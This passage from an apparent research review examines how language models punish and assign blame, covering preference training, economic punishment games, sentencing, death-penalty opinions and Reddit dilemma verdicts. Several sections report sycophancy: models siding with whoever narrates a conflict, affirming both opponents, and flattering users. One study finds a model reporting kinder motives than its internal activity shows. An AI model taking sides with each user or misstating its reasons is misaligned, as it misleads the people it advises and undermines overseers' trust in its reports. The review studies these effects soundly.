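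These comparisons covered many subjects. If general values take that many comparisons to change, the few thousand about justice in HH-RLHF may not be enough to replace what a model learned about punishment in pretraining. The experiments didn't test this directly, and a small number of comparisons could have more effect if they were all consistent with each other.

### Do preferences make a model more punitive?

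The most direct evidence concerns the death penalty, which is only one kind of punishment. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three reward models trained on standard preference data, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

According to the paper's summary, this bias was weakest or even reversed for taxes and the death penalty. For the death penalty, however, the reversal appears only in a separate group of models that the researchers trained to recognise true statements. In the models trained on standard preference data, left-leaning death-penalty statements scored about half a point higher than right-leaning ones. This suggests that such reward models don't favour execution. It can't show that the raters caused the difference,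 because the three models had different starting points and training methods, and the researchers didn't measure their bias before preference training.

Bhatia and colleagues measured their fine-tuned models before and after training them further on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, another common dataset, in which a language model rather than people rated the answers. They concluded that this training did little to change the models' opinions on any topic they tested. In the figures they gave for UltraFeedback, on abortion, immigration and climate change, all but two of the changes in average probability were 0.20 or less. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, though, because one method raised support for climate action by 0.27.

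They found that the chosen and rejected answers in each pair usually took nearly the same stance and differed more in length, tone and style. If both answers oppose the death penalty, a rater who picks the clearer one teaches the model to write clearly. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models write similar answers, and it means the weak effect may come from the datasets rather than from preference training itself.

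To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answer as preferred throughout one version of the data, and the opposing answer throughout another. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, now changed the models' opinions substantially. In the smaller Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, the probability of opposing the death penalty rose by 0.81 when opposing answers were preferred, and the probability of supporting it rose by 0.30 when supportive answers were preferred. The corresponding increases in a Qwen model were 0.50 and 0.16.

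Preference data can make a model more or less favourable to a severe punishment, and it seems easier to train these models against the death penalty than for it. Bhatia and colleagues argue that this method strengthens a model's existing opinions more easily than it reverses them. That would explain the difference if the models leaned against execution before training.

The training method also mattered. With proximal policy optimisation, which uses a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the original model, the same Llama model's opposition to the death penalty rose by only 0.14 and its support didn't rise at all. The researchers attribute the small changes to the penalty for moving away. But they set that penalty at 0.05, which is weak enough that optimal training would turn the 60% majority in the cashier example into near certainty. Training probably either stopped well short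 of that optimum or used a reward model that didn't clearly separate the two stances.

None of these studies isolates the effect of human preference data on how severely a model punishes. The closest is the experiment with opposing answers, but the researchers chose which answers to mark as preferred, and they measured opinions about the death penalty rather than sentences for particular offenders. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on the choices of punitive raters and another on the choices of lenient ones. Both groups would have to see the same pairs of answers, and both models would have to respond to the same thefts and assaults.

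Even a model that favours harsh punishment might not have learned retribution. One of the pairs that Bhatia and colleagues used was about how to handle violent criminals. The answer in favour of the death penalty said that it was just, would stop offenders from killing again, and would deter others. A model trained to prefer that answer could have learned to value desert, incapacitation or deterrence, or simply to support executions.

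## How severely do language models punish?

In economic games, language models punish unfair players more often than people do. But in other tests, they mostly oppose the death penalty, and they favour rewarding good behaviour over punishing bad behaviour when a game allows either. How severely they punish depends largely on which responses are available and what the prompt tells them to consider, so it makes little sense to call models harsh or lenient in general.

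### Punishing an unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of models with people, used a version of the third-party punishment game that Kenyan farmers and Hadza foragers also played. It compared 1,159 Chinese-speaking adults with 4,068 simulated players. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each played 1,017 characters, whose ages, genders and psychological test scores the researchers copied from real participants.

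In each of 60 rounds, two players had jointly earned 30 points, and one of them divided the points between the two. The divider either split them equally or took a larger share, which ranged from 16 to 20 points. An observer with 10 points could accept the split or give up points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The number required varied from 0 to 9.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is. If a person punished half the time, a model with 12 times the odds would punish 92% of the time, and one with 45 times the odds would punish 98% of the time.

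People punished more often as the split became more unequal. The models tended to accept an equal split, but their rate of punishment jumped at 16–14 and stayed high through 20–10. A divider who took one point more than a fair share could expect to lose all 16, which is hard to defend as proportionate. The game fixes the size of the penalty, so it measures how readily a model punishes rather than what penalty it would choose. But an observer who thinks the penalty is excessive can decline to use it, and people declined more often than the models when the inequality was small.

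The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people. People punished less when it cost them more, and so did three of the models, but the effect was weaker. GPT-3.5 punished slightly more as the cost rose. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game with 104 simulated players and 54 people, and emphasises that models respond to cost and to the degree of unfairness, which is compatible with a weak response. Points are worth nothing to a model, but they were also worth little to the people, who earned a hundredth of a yuan for each one.

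The observer could not compensate the player who got the smaller share. People often don't punish the offender when they can compensate the victim instead, so the game may make both groups look more punitive than they are. The four models are also old by now. The newest, a version of DeepSeek-R1, came out in May 2025.

### Anger and other feelings

Before deciding, players in Liu and colleagues' main study rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how intense the feeling was. Most of the models reported stronger feelings about unfair splits than people did. In a second study, the researchers left out these questions in some rounds. Both people and models punished more when they had to report their feelings. The effect was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people.

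The experiment by Liu and colleagues is good evidence that asking a model about its feelings changes its decision, but the change could come from the words alone. A model that has just reported feeling terrible about a split has to continue from that statement, and people who write that they are angry often go on to punish someone. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to make decisions and that the experiment rules out a mere pattern picked up from training text, but the second conclusion doesn't follow.

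Researchers can also try to induce anger in a model directly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) either described an emotional state in the prompt and told the model to adopt it, or added numbers to the model's internal activity that push it towards text expressing that emotion. The model, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then rated blame and punishment in short legal cases. It assigned more severe punishments when anger was induced. In experiments from the 1990s, anger about something unrelated had the same effect on people.

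Disgust made the model condemn wrongdoers more strongly, though it still condemned harmful acts more than harmless ones. Tak and colleagues found that emotions described in the prompt often had exaggerated effects, while changes to the model's internal activity had smaller and less reliable ones. The effect of anger on punishment varied between models and depended on whether the model reasoned in writing before it answered. An angry prompt may not make every model harsher, but it is still a reason for caution when a co-worker pastes in a furious account of a theft and asks what should happen to the cashier.

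### Victims, observers and all-or-nothing penalties

People usually punish more as victims than as observers, but some language models punish more as observers. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play each of several games 100 times. In one game, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it, and in another, it could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with someone else.

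| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as observer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79% | 100% |

GPT-4o almost always punished on someone else's behalf but rarely on its own behalf. OpenAI's o1 showed a similar pattern, though it punished less than GPT-4o on others' behalf. Developers train assistants to be helpful and undemanding, which might explain the gap, but the experiment didn't test this. The gap was also much smaller for the Google and DeepSeek models.

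When they were the victims, reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, punished less than ordinary models. As observers, the OpenAI and Google reasoning models also punished less, but DeepSeek's punished more, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make a model more lenient.

Several of these rates are close to 0 or 100%, and other experiments have found the same lack of variety. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated observers without individual personas punished every time, even at a setting that makes a model's answers fairly random. The simulated players varied only after the researchers gave them distinct personas.

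*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) studies a milder punishment, giving someone less money. People and models evaluated a person who had either used group statistics to judge somebody or treated the groups as equal, then decided how much of 30 cents to give that person. People gave anywhere from 0 to 30 cents, with a median of 0 for the person who used statistics and 15 for the one who treated the groups as equal. Claude always gave 0 cents to the former and 15 to the latter. GPT-4o gave 15 cents in almost every case, whichever person it was judging.

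Claude's answers match the human medians but show none of the disagreement around them. Preference optimisation can have this effect, for example by turning an option that 60% of raters prefer into one the model recommends 98% of the time, but none of these studies identified the cause. Anyone who used Claude's answers to predict how people would treat an offender would get the typical response right but badly underestimate how many people would respond differently.

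### When models can choose to reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models an alternative to punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which each player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players split it equally. If all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 divided by 7) to the player who gave it, so a player gains more by contributing nothing and still taking a share of what the others put in.

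Before each round, players could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Those who chose sanctions got another 20 tokens to spend on the other members. Each token they spent could give someone one token or take three away.

In the human experiment that this one copied, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. All nine model versions rewarded more often than they punished, with between 0.00 and 0.88 punishments per reward. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.00, although it punished 98% of the time as an observer in Li and Shirado's game.

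Part of the difference may be that some models had little to punish. None of GPT-4o's players kept nearly all their tokens. Most of o1-mini's players did, but they usually avoided the group with sanctions, so many probably could not be punished. The medium-effort version of o3-mini is a better test because all of its players joined the group with sanctions and few contributed generously. They still rewarded more often than they punished, with a punishment-to-reward ratio of 0.71. This suggests that the preference for reward is real, though perhaps weaker than it appears from the lowest figures.

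Punishment also doesn't seem to work on simulated players as it does on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares public goods games with and without punishment. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered those of models of various sizes by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some simulated players punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before anyone had a history to judge. Being punished in one round also had almost no relationship with punishing others in the next, so these players weren't retaliating. A group of models that punishes freely may therefore not gain the cooperation that makes punishment worthwhile in human groups.

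### Sentences compared with those of judges

Games involve small sums and anonymous strangers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and researchers compared their sentences with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was. The researchers interpret this closeness as a sign that well-prompted models could sentence more accurately.

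That conclusion is too generous. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average is 8 years, and the judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges even though its sentences are always two years above their average. A model that always gives 6 years scores equally well, so the measure doesn't show whether a model is harsher or more lenient than judges. Using it also means taking the average as the best available guide to the right sentence, and judges as a group can be too severe.

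The result on consistency is more useful. Two people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences because they had different judges, and models may reduce that problem. But a consistent model can still be unfair. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that a model's size, release date and country of origin had no significant effect on how fairly it treated defendants. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer or larger model will be a fairer judge.

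Models may be more cautious than people when deciding whether a defendant is guilty. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors*, repeated a mock jury experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human jurors. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the cases concerned sexual assault, and the models had a higher threshold than people for finding a defendant guilty. They also showed some of the human jurors' biases. A model can thus have a high threshold for conviction and still recommend a long sentence for a defendant it finds guilty.

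Opinions about the victim can also affect a judgment. People tend to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, and found a larger effect in them than in people. The models were slightly less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one impressive quality makes everything else about a person look better, and much less prone to it when the quality was a prestigious credential. Thinking better of the victim could make a model more likely to accept the victim's account of a dispute, though it wouldn't necessarily lead the model to recommend a longer sentence.

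### Sympathy, precedent and justice

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges. GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment.

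*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary written by Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always described them as legally irrelevant.

They see this as a limitation, because experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students are. A critic could reply that the judges were mistaken, since an appealing defendant may be just as guilty as an unpleasant one. Which view is right depends on why the defendant is sympathetic. Remorse or a desperate motive could affect what a defendant deserves in a way that charm could not. The experiment concerned an appeal rather than the length of a sentence. A model that ignores sympathy is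 harsher than judges towards defendants they would pity and more lenient towards those they would dislike.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner also covered an experiment on choosing which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made errors of law or fact, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

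Models can be rigid about either law or justice, depending on their instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The cases involved a conflict between a legal rule and what seemed just in the circumstances. People weighed the two against each other, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

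Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat more flexible when the prompt mentioned sympathy for one of the parties or asked them to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained much more rigid than people. These results partly conflict with Posner and Saran's, since similar prompts did not work on GPT-4o in the war crimes case. The difference may come from the cases or the other two models.

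Katz has found similar rigidity outside the courtroom. In experiments described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up contractual rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. Enforcing a contract this way isn't punishment, since the other party may have done nothing wrong, but someone who asks a model what they are entitled to may get a stricter answer than they would have reached themselves.

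The instruction therefore matters as much as the choice of model. If one manager asks what the disciplinary policy requires for theft and another asks what would be fair to the cashier, the same model could recommend very different penalties, with little sign of compromise between policy and fairness in either answer.

### Stated views on the death penalty

A chatbot's answer to a single question about capital punishment may depend on the wording of the question or on chance. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested models on 107 controversial issues in the United States. They wrote six neutral versions of each question, asked each version 15 times, and made the model choose between two opposing positions.

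Five models answered the full set: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Of their answers on the death penalty, 82% were against it and 17.3% were in favour. Each model supplied a fifth of the answers, so one model that usually supported the death penalty could account for nearly all of the 17.3%.

Most US polls in recent decades have found more people in favour of the death penalty for murder than against it, so these models' answers don't reflect American opinion. They are more consistent with the finding that reward models tend to score statements against the death penalty higher than statements for it. The comparison with polls is rough because poll respondents can say "don't know", but the models had to choose a side.

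The models' answers were also easy to change. When Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's debate website to the prompt, the answers generally moved towards the side with more arguments. Law and order was one of the two topics where they shifted most. If a model searches the web before it answers, its answers might therefore support or oppose the death penalty depending on which pages it finds.

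### Why harsh play and mild opinions can coexist

A model that fines nearly every unfair player and opposes nearly every execution can be consistent. Taking 16 points from a stranger is trivial compared with killing someone, and many people who support parking fines oppose the death penalty. Someone who believes wrongdoers deserve punishment can also think that execution is disproportionate, or that courts convict too many innocent people to risk it.

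The tests also offer different choices. In Liu and colleagues' game, observers could punish or do nothing, and doing nothing looks like approving the unfair split. When rewards were available, models used them more. In the death penalty question, by contrast, opposing execution doesn't mean letting murderers go free.

Training may matter as well. Economists have published many versions of these games, and the usual account is that fair-minded people pay to punish selfish ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned "punish unfairness" as the correct answer and apply it with little regard to the details. A question about capital punishment looks political, and developers often train models to be careful about politics. People also favour some policies in the abstract but reject their results in particular cases, and a model trained on human writing probably sometimes does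 the same.

### What the results show about motive

None of these tests can show whether a model punishes because an offender deserves it. A model that punishes a 16–14 split could be giving the divider what they deserve, deterring future dividers, or imitating a participant in an experiment. Opposition to the death penalty is equally ambiguous, since a model could object that it is cruel or that it doesn't deter crime.

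To test whether people punish to give offenders what they deserve or to deter crime, researchers varied facts that matter to only one of these aims, such as the offender's motive or the chance of getting caught. No one seems to have published a version of this experiment in which language models choose the punishment.

Two simulations studied related questions. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model played potential offenders in several countries, and simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the perceived penalties became more severe. The model had evidently learned that threats are supposed to deter, but this doesn't mean it would punish in order to deter. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, punishment fell by 16% when nobody else would know about it, a drop the study attributes to concern for reputation. But the simulated players had no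 reputation outside the game, and the model may just have been imitating how people behave when others are watching.

Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable alternative. Posner doubts that the reasons in an AI-written judgment are what led to the decision. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, provide related evidence. They had a model rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, then compared those ratings with estimates of how strongly the model's internal activity represented each motive. On a scale where 0 matched texts that described a selfish motive and 1 matched texts that described concern for others, the internal estimate was 0.05 when the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, but the model's stated rating was 0.79. The model also overstated the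 doctor's sense of duty. The two measures didn't differ significantly for self-interest or the wish to harm the colleague.

These judgments were about somebody else's motives, and a model might explain its own decisions more or less accurately. But they show that a model can report a good motive much more strongly than it seems to represent it. A model's claim that it punished only to protect others therefore needs to be tested against its decisions.

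A proper test would give models new cases, because their training data probably includes the embezzlers and polluters from the original studies. It would vary the offender's motive, the chance of detection and whether anyone would hear about the penalty, and it would let the model choose repayment or an apology as well as punishment. It would also have to avoid mentioning deterrence, because models have learned the textbook argument that crimes which are hard to detect need heavier penalties, and a prompt that mentioned it might only show that they can apply it.

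## How do language models assign blame?

In familiar cases, language models mostly blame the same people humans do. But their verdicts often change with how someone tells the story or asks the question. Even a model that reaches the same verdict as humans may give different reasons or disagree about what should happen as a result.

### A forum for judging strangers

The most common test uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where a narrator describes a conflict and readers reply with a standard verdict. Readers can blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Researchers give a language model the same post and compare its verdict with the readers'.

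*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted 1.26 million of these verdicts on 7,500 posts. About 57% blamed only the other person, 30% blamed only the narrator, 7% blamed nobody and 6% blamed everyone. A model that always took the narrator's side would agree with more than half of the verdicts.

The forum records the intuitions of English-speaking internet users who choose to judge strangers' quarrels. There seems to be no survey of who they are, and in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) the researchers had to infer most commenters' age and gender. People on Yasawa, who judged accidents harshly, might well vote differently. The forum's users also hear only one side of each quarrel.

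*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier collection of 32,000 of these dilemmas, with 625,000 judgments, in which opinion was often divided. If a test treats the most popular verdict as correct, a model that agrees with a large minority is marked wrong.

The 2021 analysis found that readers were more likely to blame male narrators than female ones. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) rejects bias as the explanation, and men may describe different conflicts than women do. When testing a model, researchers can change only the genders in a conflict. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) did this with conflicts such as one about a boyfriend who drops used contact lenses around the house. It reports a bias in favour of women that goes beyond leniency.

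### The same conflict, told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much models' verdicts depend on how a dilemma is told. They collected 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025, choosing recent posts to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Another language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged all the versions.

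Rewrites that made only trivial changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. That is no more than the models vary when they judge the same post repeatedly. Rewrites that changed the point of view flipped 24.3%, mostly from blaming one person to blaming everyone or no one. These rewrites either told the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?".

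Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the narrator can make an act seem more or less deliberate. They didn't ask people to judge the rewritten stories, so we don't know how often human verdicts would have flipped.

A third group of rewrites, which added a hint about who was to blame, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question, three of the four changed their verdict and blamed the narrator. Across all the posts, such self-justification slightly increased blame of the narrator, so these models weren't simply agreeing with narrators' views of themselves.

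The format of the question made an even larger difference. In 1,200 cases, the researchers asked for a verdict before an explanation, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. These formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

When the researchers gave the models just the story, with no instructions, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict. Most of the other answers offered support and practical advice. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so 38.2% isn't the usual rate for the forum. Another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and human checkers agreed with each other on the exact category only 66.1% of the time. But they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator, so sorting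 errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Most people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot don't ask it to choose from a list of verdicts, so a model that blames narrators fairly often in a test may rarely blame its actual users. Even with written reasoning, four models changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample.

### Leniency or taking sides?

In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave models forum posts whose readers had blamed the narrator. On average, the models cleared 42% of these narrators, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. This could mean that models are lenient towards wrongdoers, or that they side with whoever is talking to them. These posts can't show which, because the wrongdoer is always the narrator.

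Suppose a cashier who took 400 pounds describes the theft to a model, and then a co-worker describes the same theft in a separate conversation.

| | Cashier tells the story | Co-worker tells the story |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | Clears the cashier | Clears the cashier |
| Model that sides with the narrator | Clears the cashier | Blames the cashier |

According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues ran this kind of test and found that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the conflicts. Leniency towards the wrongdoer can't explain this, because a lenient model would also tell the victim that the other person had done nothing wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, since supporting both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgments. However, a model could consistently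 clear both people if it judged that nobody was at fault, so the test works best when somebody clearly did wrong.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the same tendency with 60 invented disputes. The researchers described each dispute from both parties' points of view, using the same facts, and measured how likely the model was to answer "You" or "Them". In one dispute, a roommate thinks everyone should wash the dinner dishes immediately rather than leave them to soak. The user holds that opinion in one version and the opponent holds it in the other, so the researchers can separate the model's support for washing up promptly from its support for the user.

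Kindness is different from taking sides, but some tests count both as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also count validating the user's feelings and softening criticism as signs of sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote human comments that blamed the narrator to acknowledge the narrator's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the comments scored as much more sycophantic. A model can tell the cashier that it understands how desperate the week was and that the theft was still wrong. *FIGS* (2026) similarly notes that tests using both perspectives measure siding with the user more directly than scores that count warmth.

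Models probably both side with the narrator and judge more leniently than people do. Affirming both sides of a conflict is strong evidence that they side with the narrator, and a comparison in English and Chinese found nearly all of 13 models more lenient than people. For a mediator, taking sides is a bigger problem than leniency. A consistently lenient model would give the cashier and the co-worker the same account of who was at fault, whereas one that sides with each of them could make both more certain that the other is to blame. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering advice can also make people less inclined to act considerately.

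### Matching verdicts, different motives

Blame usually depends on why someone acted, and models can agree with people about an act while disagreeing about its motive. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two human samples, of 125 and 742 people. Both the models and the people judged a doctor who knew about fraudulent billing and either kept quiet or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much ratings rose or fell on a six-point scale when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the 125-person sample.

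| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both judged a doctor more favorably when the doctor spoke up. People attributed the report to duty and possibly some hostility, while every model attributed it to a desire to help. People tended to think less of the doctor's character when they suspected hostility, but this link was weaker in four of the five models.

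These judgments were about someone who exposed a wrong, so they don't show that models also attribute kind motives to wrongdoers. Still, a model that overlooks spite could misjudge a workplace dispute. If a co-worker reports the cashier over 5 pounds after months of feuding, a person might blame both, but a model with this bias might judge the co-worker to be simply conscientious.

### Matching verdicts, different reasons

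*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models for a verdict and a reason on 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used test of moral judgment. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict in 88 to 89% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

People and models differed more in their reasons. In one case, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and replies that they don't have to, because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The models also cited broken promises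 much less often than people did.

People also cited desert more often than the leading models did. In cases about what someone deserves, "deserved" made up 52% of people's reasons and 44% of the leading models'. In one case, a person who sells a customer a nice truck claims to deserve a good word from that customer. All three people who judged the case found this reasonable, but the leading models didn't. Most of these cases concern benefits rather than penalties, so they don't show whether models are also reluctant to say that someone deserves punishment.

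People's reasons also varied a lot, so the contrast is smaller than the verdict figures suggest. When two people explained why an act was wrong, the principles they chose overlapped by 0.42 on average, where 1 would mean identical choices. The overlap between people and models was only slightly lower, at 0.35. The leading models overlapped with each other much more, at 0.69. They therefore draw on a narrower set of reasons than people do, and someone who consults several of them may not get different perspectives. The human judges came from a pool of only five people with broadly Central European backgrounds, so a larger and more varied group might have differed more.

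### Intention, luck and carelessness

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models responded to most of the same facts as people, but the effects were exaggerated and the responses varied less. These models are now several generations old, but later work has often found the same pattern.

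In one famous vignette, a company chairman approves a profitable plan without caring that it will affect the environment. When the plan harms the environment, 82% of people say the chairman did so intentionally. When it helps, only 23% say so, although the chairman's attitude is the same. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro showed this tendency more strongly than people, labeling the harm intentional every time and the help intentional never. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that the tendency was weak in models that had only been pretrained and stronger after fine-tuning.

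Luck had a similar effect. People who learned of a bad outcome judged the same conduct as more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment, as in the case of Hal and Peter, the two drunk drivers. The largest of these effects in people was 0.83, while the effects in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Each figure is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, so the models' effects are larger partly because their answers varied so little.

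People who saw both outcomes side by side mostly recognised that the lucky and unlucky person had been about equally careless, but they still blamed and punished the unlucky one more. Similarly, GPT-4's negligence ratings for the two people no longer differed detectably, but it still rated the unlucky one higher on blame and punishment. Claude 2.1's blame ratings differed even more.

A newer benchmark separates responsibility from blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions. In one case, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader picks one where workers are cleaning. The platoon leader and a soldier know this, but the general doesn't. The model has to decide how responsible each person is for the workers' injuries and, separately, how much each is to blame.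 A good answer depends on whether each person meant to act, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it and had a duty to do so.

The language models only partly agreed with human judgments, though larger models tended to agree more. Yu and colleagues also identified some of the factors from theories of human blame in the models' internal activity. When they artificially strengthened one of these factors, the models' judgments changed in the direction the theories predict. This is better evidence than a matching verdict because it suggests that the factors help produce the judgment. However, the human answers came from two psychology experts, and the researchers dropped every question on which the experts disagreed.

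Induced anger can affect blame as well as punishment. Tak and colleagues found that anger tended to make models blame careless people more, at least when the models reasoned before answering.

### Rightly and wrongly convicted prisoners

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. It then compared ratings from 374 Americans with those from four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

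One scenario described someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.6 on average, but their rating fell to −1.35 when "rightfully" replaced "wrongfully". GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. Similarly, people strongly condemned cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" but not "to shave him", while GPT-4o-mini condemned both about equally.

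Across all 30 scenarios, the change in wording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1's ratings moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. That fits GPT-4o-mini's answers, but GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and we can't tell from these results whether current models make the same mistake.

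Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found almost the opposite problem. The models they tested often changed their verdicts when the conflict stayed the same. A fair judge has to respond to the facts that matter and ignore the way someone presents them. High agreement with people on well-known cases is weak evidence of either ability.

### Blaming patients without denying them care

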